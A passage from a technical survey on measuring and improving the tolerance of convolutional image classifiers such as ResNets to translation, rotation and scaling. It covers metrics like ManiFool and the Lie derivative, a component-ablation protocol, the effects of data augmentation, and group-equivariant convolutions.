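A value of 0 means the output did not change, and a value of 1 means it changed as much as if the digit belonged to another class. Averaging the values at each distance from the centre turns the map into a curve, which makes networks easier to compare.

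Kauderer-Abrams compared five small networks with different numbers of convolution and pooling layers, training each once on centred digits and once on an equally large set of randomly moved digits. Every network trained on moved digits was less sensitive to movement than every network trained on centred ones, and the choice of layers mattered much less. However, all five had a fully connected layer after the convolutions, where a ResNet has global average pooling, so the result may understate how much architecture matters in a ResNet.

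A regular grid of high and low values in a map suggests that strides are at fault, while high values near one edge suggest padding. But the map describes the whole network, so the effects of several faults can overlap.

### ManiFool

Mapping every combination becomes impractical when rotation, scaling and shear vary along with position. ManiFool, an algorithm from Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, instead searches for the smallest transformation that changes an image's label:

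1. Pick a rival class and compute how each pixel affects the gap between its score and the current label's score.
2. Keep only the part of this gradient that a small geometric transformation can produce.
3. Transform the image slightly in the direction that narrows the gap, adding some of the previous step's direction.
4. Repeat until the label changes.
5. Do the same for the other most probable classes and keep the smallest transformation found.

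The size of a transformation is the length of the path the image follows through pixel space as the transformation grows from zero, divided by the norm of the image. A network's invariance score is the average size over many images, so a higher score is better.

Like the gradient search that failed for Engstrom and colleagues, ManiFool can get stuck before it finds the best answer. Kanbak and colleagues compared it on 1,000 MNIST digits with Manitest, which searches a grid of transformations. For translation alone, ManiFool overestimated robustness by about 9%, with a score of 1.68 against Manitest's 1.54. For translation, rotation and scaling together, the scores were 1.26 and 1.25, and ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image while Manitest took 29.5. The comparison used a small network, so the error on ImageNet networks could be larger.

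On 5,000 ImageNet images, deeper networks were more invariant within both the VGG and ResNet families. Depth does not explain the differences between families, because ResNet-18 was less invariant than the shallower VGG-16. The number of parameters does not explain them either, since VGG-16 has more parameters than ResNet-50 but was less invariant. Under random transformations, the order changed somewhat, and ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did better than the VGGs.

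These rankings cannot show which component is at fault, because the two families differ in several components and deeper ResNets are also more accurate on ordinary images.

### Equivariance error at each layer

To look inside the network, Zhang compared two versions of each layer's features. One comes from moving the image and then computing the features, the other from computing the features and then moving them. If F_l(x) is the output of layer l, enlarged to the size of the image, then

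error at layer l = D(F_l(T(x)), T(F_l(x))),

where D is the cosine distance. In his VGG, the error rose sharply at the subsampling steps, and BlurPool removed these sharp rises.

The measurement shows where error first appears, but later layers are harder to judge. An error at layer 10 may have started at layer 3, and the layers in between can enlarge or shrink it.

### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, separate the error that each layer creates from the error it receives. Let T_t be a translation by a distance t, which need not be a whole number of pixels. The Lie derivative of a function f is

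Lf(x) = d/dt [T_(−t) f(T_t x)] at t = 0.

The derivative Lf(x) measures how fast the output of f, once moved back, changes as the image is moved slightly. If f is equivariant, the expression in brackets always equals f(x), so the derivative is zero. Class scores have no position, so they are not moved back. The local equivariance error is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over many images, divided by the number of outputs. Replacing T_t with a rotation or a change of size gives the error for those transformations.

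The derivative obeys a chain rule. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J·(Lh)(x),

where J is the Jacobian of f, the matrix of rates at which its outputs change with its inputs. The first term is the error that f creates, and the second is the error from h after f has enlarged or reduced it. Repeating this for N layers gives

L(network) = Σ J_i·Lf_i, summed over i = 1, …, N,

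where J_i is the Jacobian of everything after layer i.

Errors from different layers can cancel. For example, a network might have two layers with one output each. The first creates an error of 0.2, which the second triples to 0.6. The second also adds its own error of −0.5, so the whole network has an error of only 0.1. Gruver and colleagues report the size of each layer's contribution, and here the sizes add up to 1.1. A large contribution therefore suggests that a layer may be at fault, but removing that layer's error could make the network worse if it was cancelling another layer's error.

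Gruver and colleagues applied the method to pretrained networks, using 100 ImageNet test images. In the convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and from nonlinear layers such as ReLU. In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for translation. They take this as evidence that aliasing is the main source of error for all three transformations.

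Their theory explains how aliasing does this. Suppose a pattern has n cycles across the feature map and strength H, and sampling turns it into a false pattern with m cycles. For a translation in one dimension at speed v, it contributes

(2π)²·H²·v²·(m − n)²

to the squared error. On a grid of 56 positions, for example, a pattern with 30 cycles becomes one with m = −26. The minus sign means that the false pattern moves left when the image moves right, like the wheels that seem to spin backwards on film.

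The Lie derivative and whole-pixel tests can give different results for ReLU, which passes any whole-pixel test but creates aliasing that shows up under fractional movement. A one-pixel translation exposes aliasing at a stride of 2, so Gruver and colleagues' claim that whole-pixel tests overlook aliasing completely is too strong for whole networks. The Lie derivative covers only very small movements, so a low error does not guarantee a correct label after a 45-degree rotation.

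Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance error in 410 classifiers and found that it was lower in more accurate networks. At equal accuracy, it did not differ significantly between convolutional networks and vision transformers. Anyone comparing two components therefore has to rule out the possibility that one network is simply better trained. Equivariance error was also higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images unlike either, so a diagnosis should use the kind of images on which the network fails.

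### Separate scores for equivariance and invariance

When features change after a transformation, the network may have lost information about the image or only rearranged it. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, introduced two scores to distinguish these cases. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect a layer's features for a batch of images and for transformed copies of them.
2. Arrange each set as a matrix with one row per position and one column per combination of image and channel.
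3. Keep the main patterns in each matrix, enough to account for 99% of the variance.
4. Use canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of the patterns in one matrix that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other.

If ρ_i is the correlation of the i-th pair and w_i and v_i are its two lists of weights, then

equivariance score = mean of ρ_i
invariance score = mean of ρ_i·|cos(w_i, v_i)|.

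The equivariance score is high if a linear formula can recover the original features from the transformed ones. The invariance score also requires the weights to match, which means the information has stayed in the same place. In a check on MNIST features, unchanged features scored near 1 on both. When the features were moved, rotated or resized, equivariance stayed above 0.85 but invariance fell sharply. Unrelated features scored near 0 on both.

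Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and tested it with rotations of up to 15 degrees, translations of up to 5% and size changes of up to 10%. Equivariance fell with depth from about 0.95, while invariance rose from about 0.11 in the early layers to 0.34 in the deepest. Both scores settled within the first ten passes through the training data. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 showed the same pattern.

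A classifier should eventually discard position, so a fall in equivariance with depth is not in itself a fault. The SEIS score is also looser than the usual definition of equivariance, because it allows any linear rearrangement of the features, even one that scrambles positions, whereas a true translation moves everything by the same distance. SEIS is therefore more useful for comparing the same layer in two versions of a network than for judging one layer alone.

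### Stability relative to noise

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, tested small smooth warps, in which neighbouring pixels move by similar amounts and the border stays fixed. They compared each warp τ with random noise η that changes the pixel values by the same total amount:

R = mean of ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / mean of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖².

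In practice, the measurements used medians, and warps that moved pixels by about one position. An R of 1 means the network is as sensitive to warping as to noise. Modern networks had an R near 1 before training and generally between 0.01 and 0.1 afterward.

Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, R tracked the error on ordinary test images closely, with a correlation of 0.97 on logarithmic scales. The best fit was

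test error ≈ 0.2·√R,

so an R of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 2%, and an R of 0.1 to about 6%. Depth and skip connections predicted R much less well than test error did. Within a trained network, R fell steadily from layer to layer, so no single layer was responsible for the improvement.

R can fall either because the network has become more stable under warping or because it has become more sensitive to noise. Petrini and colleagues found that larger training sets always increased sensitivity to noise, while sensitivity to warping rose in some cases and fell in others. In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022), Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues trace the increased sensitivity to noise to pooling. ReLU removes the negative part of the noise, so the rest adds up instead of cancelling when it is pooled. They also found that networks gain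 stability to warps by combining channels as well as by pooling over positions. A diagnosis should therefore report sensitivity to warping and sensitivity to noise separately.

### Detecting harmful shifts without labels

Once a network is in use, nobody may have labelled the new images, so a fall in accuracy can go unnoticed. TASTE, a method from Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, looks for changes in the images that affect the classifier. For each image it computes

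r(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x)·∇f(x).

Here f(x) is the probability of the predicted class, ∇f(x) shows how that probability changes with each pixel, and Δf(x) is the sum of its second derivatives. The term ∇log p(x) points towards images more typical of the training data, and a second network estimates it. Over the training distribution p, the average of r is zero. Over a test distribution q, it is

−E[∇f(x)·∇log(q(x)/p(x))],

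where E is the average over q. A large shift thus gives a small signal if it changes the image only in ways that the classifier ignores. Kozyra and Reinert illustrate this with a network trained to subtract one number from another. Adding the same amount to both leaves the answer unchanged and gives no signal, while moving them in opposite directions gives a strong one.

The MNIST digits were placed on 64-by-64-pixel canvases so that translation would not push any part of them out of view. Translation left both accuracy and the average signal almost unchanged. Rotation lowered accuracy, and the signal grew as accuracy fell. Scores based only on how typical an image looks did not separate the two shifts. The classifier used average pooling throughout and a global average at the end, which favours stability under translation, so the contrast between translation and rotation may be weaker for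 an ordinary ResNet on photographs.

TASTE is less reliable for single images. On CIFAR-10-P, a set of small changes that includes translation, rotation and scaling, it scored a changed image higher than an ordinary one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler method based on the classifier's scores reached 61%. Many of these changes are harmless, so a method meant to detect harmful changes should not flag them all. TASTE can map its signal onto the pixels of an image, but it does not divide the signal among the network's layers.

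### A protocol for one failing ResNet

Suppose a ResNet-50 often changes its label when objects move. The procedure below first separates the effects of strides from those of the border, then tests individual components.

**One test plots the failure against displacement.** The network trains on 224-pixel images, each centred on a plain 352-pixel canvas, which leaves 64 pixels on every side. At test time, each image moves sideways by 0 to 64 pixels, one pixel at a time. The plot shows accuracy and agreement at each displacement, where agreement is the share of predicted labels that match those of the unmoved images.

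Both curves are necessary, because average accuracy can stay flat while individual labels keep changing.

**Periodic changes in agreement suggest that strides are at fault.** Strides cannot change the label at displacements of 32 and 64 pixels, which are multiples of the network's total stride. If agreement is 97% at those displacements and averages 91% in between, the three-point loss at 32 and 64 must come from the border, and the further six-point loss is probably due to strides. If agreement is just as high at every multiple of 16, the last stride probably causes little of the loss.

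A strided skip connection and the strided convolution beside it have the same stride, so the period cannot show which one is at fault. The Lie derivative can help decide which to examine first, but confirming the cause requires new networks.

**Change one component at a time.** Train the original network and three variants with the same data and settings:

- **Padding:** replace zero padding with wrap-around padding.
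- **Normalisation:** replace batch normalisation with group normalisation, without adding weight standardisation.
- **Skip downsampling:** use ResNet-D's average pooling in the three strided skip connections.

After replacing a component, it is necessary to retrain the network because the other filters have adapted to the old component. Without retraining, the experiment would also test how well those filters work on values unlike those they were trained on.

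**Repeating the training with several seeds** helps show whether a difference could be chance. A seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training images. If agreement varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages over n seeds has a standard error of s·√(2/n). With s = 0.3 points and five seeds, the standard error is 0.19 points, so a difference of less than about 0.4 points could easily be chance.

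To compare variants with the original network at equal clean accuracy (accuracy on unmoved images), one can train the original for several different lengths of time and plot agreement against clean accuracy. A variant has improved stability beyond what its general accuracy explains only if it lies above this curve.

| Result | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrap-around padding raises agreement at 32 and 64 pixels to 100% | The border caused the loss there | How much the border matters in photographs without plain margins |
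| Agreement at 32 and 64 pixels stays below 100% with wrap-around padding | The test or the code contains an error, because the proof allows no change | Anything about the strides |
| Group normalisation raises agreement | The type of normalisation matters with this training | That outdated stored averages were the reason |
| Averaging in the skip connections makes the dips shallower | The strided skip connections contribute to the failure | Whether reduced aliasing or the use of all four positions helped |
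| A variant changes nothing measurable | Replacing that component alone does not help | That the component is harmless in combination with others |
| Agreement and clean accuracy rise together along the original curve | The variant is a better classifier | Any particular effect on translation |

Two of the open questions have simple follow-up tests. Re-estimating the stored averages in the original network at each displacement would show whether agreement recovers. Training all eight combinations of the three changes would show whether they have combined effects, and would take 40 runs with five seeds per combination. If two changes help together but neither helps alone, repairing one fault probably has no visible benefit while the other remains.

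The same variants and seeds can be used to test rotation, with angle in place of displacement, but the period test no longer applies. None of the three changes makes a filter respond equally to vertical and horizontal edges. If every variant loses about the same accuracy at 45 degrees, the training images are the next thing to vary.

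## What training data and augmentation teach

Convolution gives a ResNet no built-in tolerance of rotation or changes of size, and strides and zero padding weaken its tolerance of translation. The network has to learn the rest from training. It usually learns to handle the kinds of image, and the ranges of size and angle, in its training data, though the tolerance of translation it learns can generalize beyond that data.

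### Photographers' habits

Random cropping shows a network each ImageNet photograph at many positions, but Azulay and Weiss point out that the tolerance to one-pixel translation the network learns this way covers only images similar to the training examples.

The training photographs are also less varied than their number suggests. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes by hand in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers. Almost all the pictures were close-ups with the face in the centre, so the position of the eyes and the distance between them varied little. A statistical test across ImageNet's categories also pointed to strong bias in the position and size of objects.

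To find out whether this bias matters, they measured how typical each of 1,000 validation images was by comparing its ResNet-50 features, taken after global average pooling, with those of the ten most similar training images. A one-pixel translation almost never changed the label of the most typical images, but it changed the label of the least typical nearly 30% of the time, even though every image was an ordinary crop. Three different networks gave similar results.

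Networks are also less confident on atypical images, and when two classes score almost equally, a tiny change to the image can switch the prediction. Low confidence seems to be only part of the explanation, because Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence predicted the other networks' stability less well than similarity to the training images did.

More augmentation made predictions stable on a wider range of images but did not make the networks stable in general. One study trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, with images shrunk and moved around on a black background, and with images enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation helped mainly at the image sizes it covered. According to the study, complete invariance could also reduce accuracy when test images share photographers' habits in placing objects, because a network that ignores position cannot use those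 habits.

### Objects look larger in training than in testing

The usual cropping and resizing of ImageNet images adds a bias by making the same object tend to look larger in training than in testing, as Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*. In training, random resized cropping picks a rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. In testing, the program resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and cuts a 224-pixel square from the middle.

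Suppose a photograph is 500 pixels square and contains a dog 100 pixels wide. If the crops are square, the network receives the dog at these widths:

| Image given to the network | Width of the dog (pixels) | Test width ÷ this width |
|---|---|---|
| Training crop of 8% of the area | 158 | 0.32 |
| Training crop of 25% | 90 | 0.57 |
| Training crop of 54% | 61 | 0.84 |
| Training crop of 100% | 45 | 1.14 |
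| Test image | 51 | 1 |

The average crop covers 54% of the photograph, as *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) notes. To average the size ratio itself, let σ be the side of the crop divided by the side of the photograph. The area σ² is equally likely to take any value from 0.08 to 1, so

mean of σ = (2/3)·(1 − 0.08^1.5)/(1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.71
mean ratio of test size to training size = 0.71 · 256/224 ≈ 0.81.

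Touvron and colleagues give the ratio as about 0.80. To cancel it, they enlarge the test images to 224/0.80 = 280 pixels. ResNet-50 can process images of this size because global average pooling accepts a feature map of any size. For the bottom row of the next table, they also retrained the linear classifier and the last batch normalisation layer at the new size.

| Side of test image (pixels) | 128 | 224 | 288 | 384 | 448 |
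|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, network unchanged (%) | 65.4 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| Accuracy, last layers retrained (%) | 67.7 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 79.0 | 78.4 |

The unchanged network did best at 288 pixels, close to the predicted 280. Retraining helped more the further the test size was from the 224 pixels used in training, because the size of the final feature map affects the distribution of the channel averages, and the old classifier had been trained only on values typical of 224 pixels. Together, the larger test size and retraining recovered two points of accuracy without changing any convolution filters.

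Larger test images also contain more detail, which could raise accuracy by itself. When Touvron and colleagues trained with crops of a fixed size instead, raising the test resolution from 224 to 256 pixels increased accuracy by only 0.6 points, and raising it to 384 reduced accuracy by 2.9 points. A network trained on 160-pixel images scored 77.3% on 224-pixel test images, slightly more than the network trained at 224, even though its training images had less detail. Both results suggest that object size matters as well as detail.

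The crops may also help explain why ResNets tolerate enlargement better than reduction. An object in a training crop is between 0.875 and 3.1 times as wide as in the ordinary test image. Enlarging the test image by half keeps objects within that range, but halving its size puts them well below it. The range of crops is unlikely to be the whole reason, because objects also vary in size between photographs and shrinking an image destroys detail.

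### Small crops and large translations

Gunasekar found that very mild augmentation can protect a convolutional network against translations larger than any in training. The ResNet-18 with group normalisation trained on CIFAR-10 crops that shifted the images by at most four pixels. In tests with shifts of up to eight pixels in each direction, it scored only 0.3 points lower at its worst position than at its best. Training with shifts of at most one pixel made the convolutional networks almost as stable. On TinyImageNet, with its 64-pixel images, training shifts of up to four pixels were enough for translations of up to 16 pixels.

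The architecture contributes to this result. Gunasekar gave the same four-pixel crops to CaiT, a vision transformer, and to ResMLP, which has neither convolution nor attention. Both scored about 87.7% on centred CIFAR-10 images and lost more accuracy when the images moved. A much stronger mixture of augmentations, which included erasing patches and blending images, raised CaiT's accuracy to 97.3% and ResMLP's to 96.0%. Even with the stronger mixture, on TinyImageNet, CaiT's accuracy began to fall once the horizontal and vertical displacements added up to more than 20 pixels, and ResMLP's after 14. The convolutional networks maintained their accuracy up to 32 pixels.

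The network's strides are one possible explanation. Gunasekar enlarged the 48-pixel canvas to 224 pixels, so crops that shifted the image by up to four pixels either way spread its position over about 37 pixels of the network's input. This version of ResNet-18 has a total stride of 16, so its response to translation repeats every 16 pixels, apart from border effects. The crops therefore already covered most positions relative to the sampling grid. This explanation is a conjecture, and it fits the one-pixel crops less well because they give only three positions along each axis. Repeating the experiment with different total strides would test it.

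The result looks more optimistic than Azulay and Weiss's, but they varied image size, which Gunasekar kept the same in training and testing. The learned tolerance seems to extend more readily to longer translations of familiar-looking images than to images at unfamiliar sizes. Gunasekar also measured average accuracy at each position, not the stability of individual labels.

### Training on the worst of ten transformations

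Augmentation does less for worst-case accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues compared several ways of training networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with translations of about a tenth of the image. Worst-case accuracy is again measured on the most damaging of 775 combinations for each image.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, worst | ImageNet, unchanged | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, worst |
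|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random crops | 90.3 | 54.6 | 1.9 | 70.8 | 59.1 | 16.5 |
| Standard training | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| Random rotations and translations | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| Worst of ten | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

Ordinary cropping nearly doubled worst-case accuracy on ImageNet, although it includes no rotation. Adding random rotations and translations greatly improved the CIFAR-10 results, but on ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by ten points.

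The ImageNet comparison may be unfair to random augmentation. Under the worst translation alone, the augmented network scored 45.7%, compared with 60.4% after standard training and 45.2% after training without crops. These scores are consistent with the rotated and translated copies having replaced the usual crops instead of adding to them.

On CIFAR-10, the augmented network scored 91.8% under random translation and 79.0% under the worst translation for each image. A network trained on the full range of translations can therefore do well on average and still misclassify many images at some translation in that range.

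Worst-of-k training aims at these failures directly. Ideally, training would find the weights θ that minimise

mean over i of the maximum over T in 𝒯 of L(f_θ(T(xᵢ)), yᵢ),

where the loss L measures how wrong the network's output is. Trying all 775 combinations at every training step would take far too long, and gradient ascent gets stuck on local peaks. Engstrom and colleagues therefore approximate the maximum:

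1. Draw ten random transformations of the training image.
2. Compute the loss for each.
3. Update the weights using only the transformation with the highest loss.

If a share q of the allowed transformations is harmful, ordinary augmentation shows the network a harmful one with probability q. Training on the worst of ten random draws raises this probability to 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰, which is 89% for q = 0.2 and about 10% for q = 0.01. The network therefore trains much more often on the cases that fail.

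The method raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet by 21 points and kept accuracy on unchanged images at 76%. Training takes about six times as long because the method calculates the loss ten times per image. Extending the range to 40 degrees helped slightly on CIFAR-10 but lowered worst-case accuracy on ImageNet to 50.2%. With the 30-degree range, about 31% of the ImageNet images that the network labels correctly can still be transformed so that it mislabels them, down from 59% after standard training.

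### Translation, scale and the data itself

Random resized cropping changes both the position and the size of objects. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos separated the two effects by training ResNet-18 on ImageNet with different crops and measuring accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Central crop of fixed size | 63.49 |
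| Central crop of random size | 67.84 |
| Crop of fixed size at a random position | 67.93 |
| Translation by up to 30%, then a central crop of fixed size | 69.14 |
| Translation by up to 30%, then a central crop of random size | 69.30 |
| Random resized crop | 70.05 |

Augmenting with translation alone gave 86% of the full gain, which is surprising because the network's convolutions already apply the same filters at every position. The network may have become more tolerant of translation, but the gain could also have come from other benefits of more varied training images.

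Bouchacourt and colleagues therefore measured invariance separately, as

1 − d(f(x), f(T(x)))/b,

where f gives the features just before the classifier, d is the cosine distance, and b is the typical distance between the features of two unrelated images. A score of 1 means that the transformation changes nothing.

Training on ImageNet made ResNet-18 more invariant to translation, even without augmentation. Random resized crops and mirroring added only a little. Average invariance to enlargement did not change, and invariance to rotation and shear fell. A vision transformer gave similar results, with slightly higher invariance to translation. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the images themselves are the main source of invariance. Networks tended to become more invariant to the ways images of the same class differ, and ImageNet's objects are mostly upright.

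This seems to conflict with Kauderer-Abrams, who found training on moved digits more important than architecture, and with Gunasekar. The datasets probably account for much of the difference. MNIST digits are centred, so augmentation is the only source of varied positions, while ImageNet photographs already have some variety. Gunasekar gives the same reason why accuracy falls more gently on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR. The average distance between features can also change little even when the number of wrong labels changes a lot.

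Augmentation does not suit every class. Random resized cropping lowered accuracy for about 12% of ImageNet classes, by up to 22 points, and Bouchacourt and colleagues found no clear pattern in which classes were affected. Rotation was a natural variation mainly for classes such as velvet and wool, which have no usual orientation. But choosing augmentations separately for each class did not significantly improve accuracy.

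### New objects at untrained positions

A network trained on dogs everywhere in the frame can recognise a dog anywhere. Recognising a new object at every position after learning it at only one is harder. Biscione and Bowers trained networks from random weights on pictures placed only at the left edge of the canvas, and most failed to recognise the objects elsewhere. Pretraining on ImageNet helped every network they tried. A pretrained VGG16 that learned handwritten letters at one position recognised 84% of them across the canvas. Without pretraining, it recognised 5%, barely above the 3.8% expected from guessing.

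ImageNet teaches many things besides tolerance of translation, so Biscione and Bowers also pretrained networks on simple pictures, such as digits or items of clothing, scattered all over the canvas. They compared the features of one picture at two positions using

I = (S − U)/(1 − U),

where S is the similarity between the two copies and U the similarity between different pictures. Subtracting U matters because some untrained networks give nearly the same features for every image. The score was usually below 0.2 before training. After pretraining it averaged 0.83 on datasets that the networks had never met.

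Later training can weaken a network's ability to recognise objects in different positions. In one experiment, networks learned to recognise rendered 3D objects all over the canvas with at least 95% accuracy. After further training on the same objects at the left edge only, their accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.6%. The loss was generally greater when the later dataset was more complex than the pretraining dataset, probably because the weights had to change more. Fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet on carefully centred photographs could have a similar effect.

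Training on objects across the whole canvas does not teach a network to recognise them at new positions if position depends on class. Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and trained VGG16 on two letters per area, with each letter appearing in only one area. The network recognised each letter only in the area where it had appeared, and when it later learned digits at one position, it did not recognise them at others.

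In another test, the top-right quarter of the image stayed empty during training, and the network partly recognised letters there. When the letters T to Z filled that quarter during training, the network no longer recognised A to S there. It may have learned to treat that position as evidence against A to S. VGG16's dense layers make this easy, and a ResNet's global average pooling might weaken the effect.

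### Learned invariance inside the network

The ideal network for handling translation keeps every layer equivariant and discards position at the end. Training can also produce an invariant classifier whose layers are not all equivariant. For example, the early layers might produce one pattern for an upright cat and an unrelated pattern for a sideways cat, and the last layer could map both to "cat".

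*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) compared ten ordinary convolutional networks with ten whose layers have rotation equivariance built in, all trained on randomly rotated MNIST digits. Every network scored above 98%. In the ordinary networks, the equivariance of the layers hardly changed after a small jump early in training, while the final features became steadily more invariant. The last layers had apparently learned to treat the rotated patterns alike.

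The learned invariance partly carried over to other kinds of image. On unfamiliar datasets, the final features of the ordinary networks were far more stable under rotation than those of untrained networks, and almost as stable as those of networks with built-in equivariance. Class probabilities were a misleading measure of invariance because untrained networks, whose outputs barely respond to any change in the input, appeared the most invariant. Kvinge and colleagues consider built-in equivariance safer where invariance is critical and unfamiliar images are likely.

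They also trained ResNet-50 and three other architectures on overhead images of ships and other maritime objects, which can point in any direction. Starting from ImageNet weights slightly raised accuracy but made the final features less invariant to rotation. This agrees with the fall in rotation invariance that Bouchacourt and colleagues measured during ImageNet training. The results for class probabilities were mixed.

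The main layer test in Kvinge and colleagues' study compares each channel with its own rotated version. It misses the case where a rotated edge excites a different channel. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, allow for this by searching for the best match among all channels:

equivariance of channel c = maximum over c′ of corr(f(T(x))_c, T(f(x))_c′).

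By this measure, early layers contained rotated versions of the same feature in different channels, but they contained about as many whether the training digits were upright or rotated. Rotating the digits made a clear difference only near the end of the network, which supports the conclusion that augmentation teaches rotation invariance in the later layers.

In a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, random crops raised translation equivariance from the middle layers onwards, but mirroring the images had no such effect. Convolution already supplies most of the translation equivariance, so training may only have to reduce the errors that strides and borders introduce.

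Bruintjes and colleagues also examined six networks pretrained on ImageNet. The more accurate ones tended to have higher translation equivariance in their early and middle layers, but rotation equivariance before pooling was barely related to accuracy. Six networks are too few for a firm conclusion. The vision transformer had low rotation equivariance in its intermediate layers and the highest of all after pooling, so one can infer little from a stable final output about how a network achieves that stability.

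### Larger models and larger datasets

When Bruintjes and colleagues made a 40-layer ResNet up to eight times wider, its intermediate layers became less equivariant to translation, while invariance at the end of the network stayed about the same. They suggest that smaller networks have a greater need to reuse features efficiently.

The evidence on very large pretrained models is about final accuracy. The accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet closed for the largest Perception Encoder but not for the smallest. This suggests that model size helps, but it doesn't show which kind of robustness improved.

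SI-Score, a synthetic test set, gives closer control by pasting cut-out objects onto new backgrounds and varying their position, size and rotation. Djolonga and colleagues proposed it in a study of how robustness depends on choices such as the amount of training data and model size. Gunasekar objects that pasting breaks the natural link between an object and its surroundings, and that the cut-outs appear imperfect. A drop in accuracy on SI-Score can therefore reflect an odd background or a ragged outline as well as an unfamiliar position. Comparing the same pasted object at several positions on the same background would remove much of this problem.

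## Networks built to respect rotation and scale

A network can learn to handle rotation from rotated training images, or its layers can be designed to handle it, as convolutional layers already do for translation. A network with such layers can classify sideways images as accurately as upright ones without having seen a sideways image in training. This is guaranteed only for certain angles, and only if the strides fit the image size and the classifier does not use orientation.

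### A vertical-edge filter on a rotated image

Take a 3 by 3 filter with −1 to the left of the centre, 1 to the right and 0 elsewhere. On an image whose left half is 0 and right half is 1, it gives 1 in the column on each side of the edge and 0 everywhere else, ignoring the image's borders.

Turning the image 90 degrees anticlockwise puts the bright half at the top. The values to the left and right of any pixel are now equal, so the filter gives 0 everywhere. Turning the original output instead would have given two rows of 1s, so filtering and rotating do not commute.

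Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, express the relation exactly. If R is a quarter turn and ⋆ stands for filtering, then

(Rx) ⋆ w = R(x ⋆ R⁻¹w).

Filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter rotated in the opposite direction, then rotating the output. A layer that applies its filter in all four 90-degree orientations therefore computes the same four maps for an image and a copy rotated by 90 degrees, except that the maps are rotated and in a different order.

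### Group convolution for quarter turns

Cohen and Welling's group convolution builds a whole network on this idea:

1. Apply each filter in four orientations and keep the four response maps.
2. In the next layer, give each filter a separate grid of weights for each of those four maps.
3. Apply this filter in four orientations too. Turning it by 90 degrees turns all four of its grids and moves each grid to the next orientation in the cycle.
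4. After the last such layer, take the maximum or mean over orientations and positions.

The table shows the first step for the edge filter. Its values are the responses beside the edge after ReLU, which sets the negative response of the filter rotated by 180 degrees to zero.

| Bright half of the image | Filter at 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
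| Top | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each quarter turn of the image moves the response to the next map and turns the line of 1s within the map with the edge, but the maximum stays the same.

Step 3 has to change both positions and orientations because later filters detect combinations of features, such as a corner made of a vertical edge beside a horizontal one. When the image rotates, both edges change position and orientation, so a filter that only rotated its grids would detect edges in the right positions but with the wrong orientations.

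For the general formula, let G be the set of all combinations of whole-pixel translations and quarter turns. Each element g stands for one position and one orientation of the filter. The first layer computes

y(g) = Σ x(p)·w(g⁻¹p), summed over all pixels p,

and later layers compute

y(g) = Σ x(h)·w(g⁻¹h), summed over all h in G.

With several channels, the layer sums over those as well. If G contains only translations, both formulas reduce to ordinary convolution. To prove equivariance, transform the input by some u in G, which replaces x(h) with x(u⁻¹h), and relabel the sum with h = uh′:

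Σ x(u⁻¹h)·w(g⁻¹h) = Σ x(h′)·w((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h′) = y(u⁻¹g).

Transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. ReLU and skip connections preserve this property, as does batch normalisation if a filter's four maps share one scale and one offset.

Cohen and Welling tested the design on rotated MNIST, in which every digit has a random orientation. They used it in place of the convolutions in a seven-layer network and halved the number of filters, which kept the number of weights about the same. The error fell from 5.03% to 2.28%. When they took the maximum over orientations after every layer instead of only at the end, the error was 3.21%, because early pooling discards the relative orientation of neighbouring features. The training digits were also rotated, so this experiment measures how efficiently a network learns rotation, not how robust it is to a shift.

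### Steerable filters for finer angles

A filter turned by 30 degrees does not fit the pixel grid, and interpolating a handful of weights distorts it. Steerable filters avoid this because a fixed set of basic filters can produce every rotated version. In the simplest case there are two, A with weights proportional to cos φ and B with weights proportional to sin φ, where φ is the direction from the centre. Since

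cos(φ − θ) = cos θ·cos φ + sin θ·sin φ,

the version of A turned by θ is cos θ·A + sin θ·B. At 30 degrees that is 0.87·A + 0.5·B.

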